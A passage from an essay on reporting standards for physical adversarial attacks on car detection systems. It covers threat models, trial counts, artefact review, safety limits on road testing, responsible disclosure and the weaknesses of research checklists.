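Digital research already has a successful model for this kind of guidance, a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 for papers that propose defences, after other researchers had quickly broken most such defences. They want every paper to state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because without one no experiment could contradict the paper's claims. A claim about a rate can't be contradicted either if the paper doesn't define the population it covers. If an attack "works in the real world" and somebody finds a street where it doesn't, anyone can save the claim by excluding that street.

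In 2020, Albert and colleagues called on conferences and journals to make authors state the limits of their trials in the methods, introduction and conclusions. They pointed to PETS, a privacy conference that already required authors to acknowledge limitations concerning particular populations. They also noted that unsuccessful attacks may be unpublishable, a problem that reporting rules alone will not solve. If a venue requires complete counts but rejects papers that report few successes, it will mostly encourage authors to stop testing early.

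Current checklists cover part of the standard. The one printed in *Frame the adversary* includes a question about error bars, which should at least prompt a team to consider whether its 900 frames came from two drives. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that introduced a checklist in 2021, lets authors answer "no" if they justify it. That is sensible for theoretical papers, but it also makes it easy for a team to excuse not calculating an interval. There is little reason for general checklists like these to cover pilots, size-matched controls or the number of separately made stickers.

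Security conferences such as USENIX Security review artefacts, meaning code and data rather than printed stickers, and award separate badges for those that are available, that function, and that let reviewers reproduce the main results. For a physical attack, reviewers can run the detector on the authors' videos and confirm the reported percentage, but they can't check whether the authors filmed 20 other videos. A simple addition would be a log of every session, with the date, the physical object tested, the planned number of runs and the outcomes.

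### Cost, safety, disclosure and box-ticking

The most serious objection to requiring many trials is the time and work they take. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley and colleagues attribute the field's reliance on limited, qualitative demonstrations to the work of making and testing patches. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs per test would take at least ten hours. If journals demanded 62 independent drives from everyone, small laboratories would probably leave the field to large companies, and the public would lose independent tests of commercial cars.

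Most of the proposed standard concerns reporting, which adds hardly any work to trials that a team has already run. Running trials in blocks, randomizing their order and testing at extra sites take effort, but they often replace trials that would have added little. A team that can run only three drives can still publish them if it limits its claim to what those drives support.

Safety limits what researchers can test. Wang and colleagues kept even their rooftop signs out of sight of public roads, and better statistics would not justify testing them at 40 mph in traffic. A safer experiment is sometimes also easier to repeat. The researchers who used the blank sheet of paper describe filming until the car "collided with the person", presumably at low speed, since the car was travelling at about 7 km/h. A cardboard cut-out would have removed the risk and stood in the same place every time. If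 the conditions that matter are too dangerous to test, the paper should say that the attack's success rate under them is unknown.

Researchers can report their results in full and still give a manufacturer time to fix a flaw. The fix may take months, but Wang and colleagues could publish the outcome for every car under a code name in the meantime. A team can publish its counts and intervals at once, because they don't help anyone copy the attack, and hold back the printable pattern, which does. Dashboard footage could identify a car, so the team can show it to reviewers in confidence and give a release date in the paper.

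Authors may also fill in the form without improving the test, since no form can make them challenge their own results in earnest. Snyder and colleagues similarly warn that statistical significance, which their own method uses, can encourage bad practice once it becomes a target. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers who propose a defence to try as hard as they can to break it. Researchers who propose an attack could likewise try to explain away their success by testing a plain sticker, repeating the test on another day or using a second car.

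A form can still make empty answers harder by using the question "How many times did you run the attack, including runs that are not in the paper?" instead of "Did you report all trials?", which a researcher can answer by ticking a box. A reviewer can compare the number of runs with the tables.
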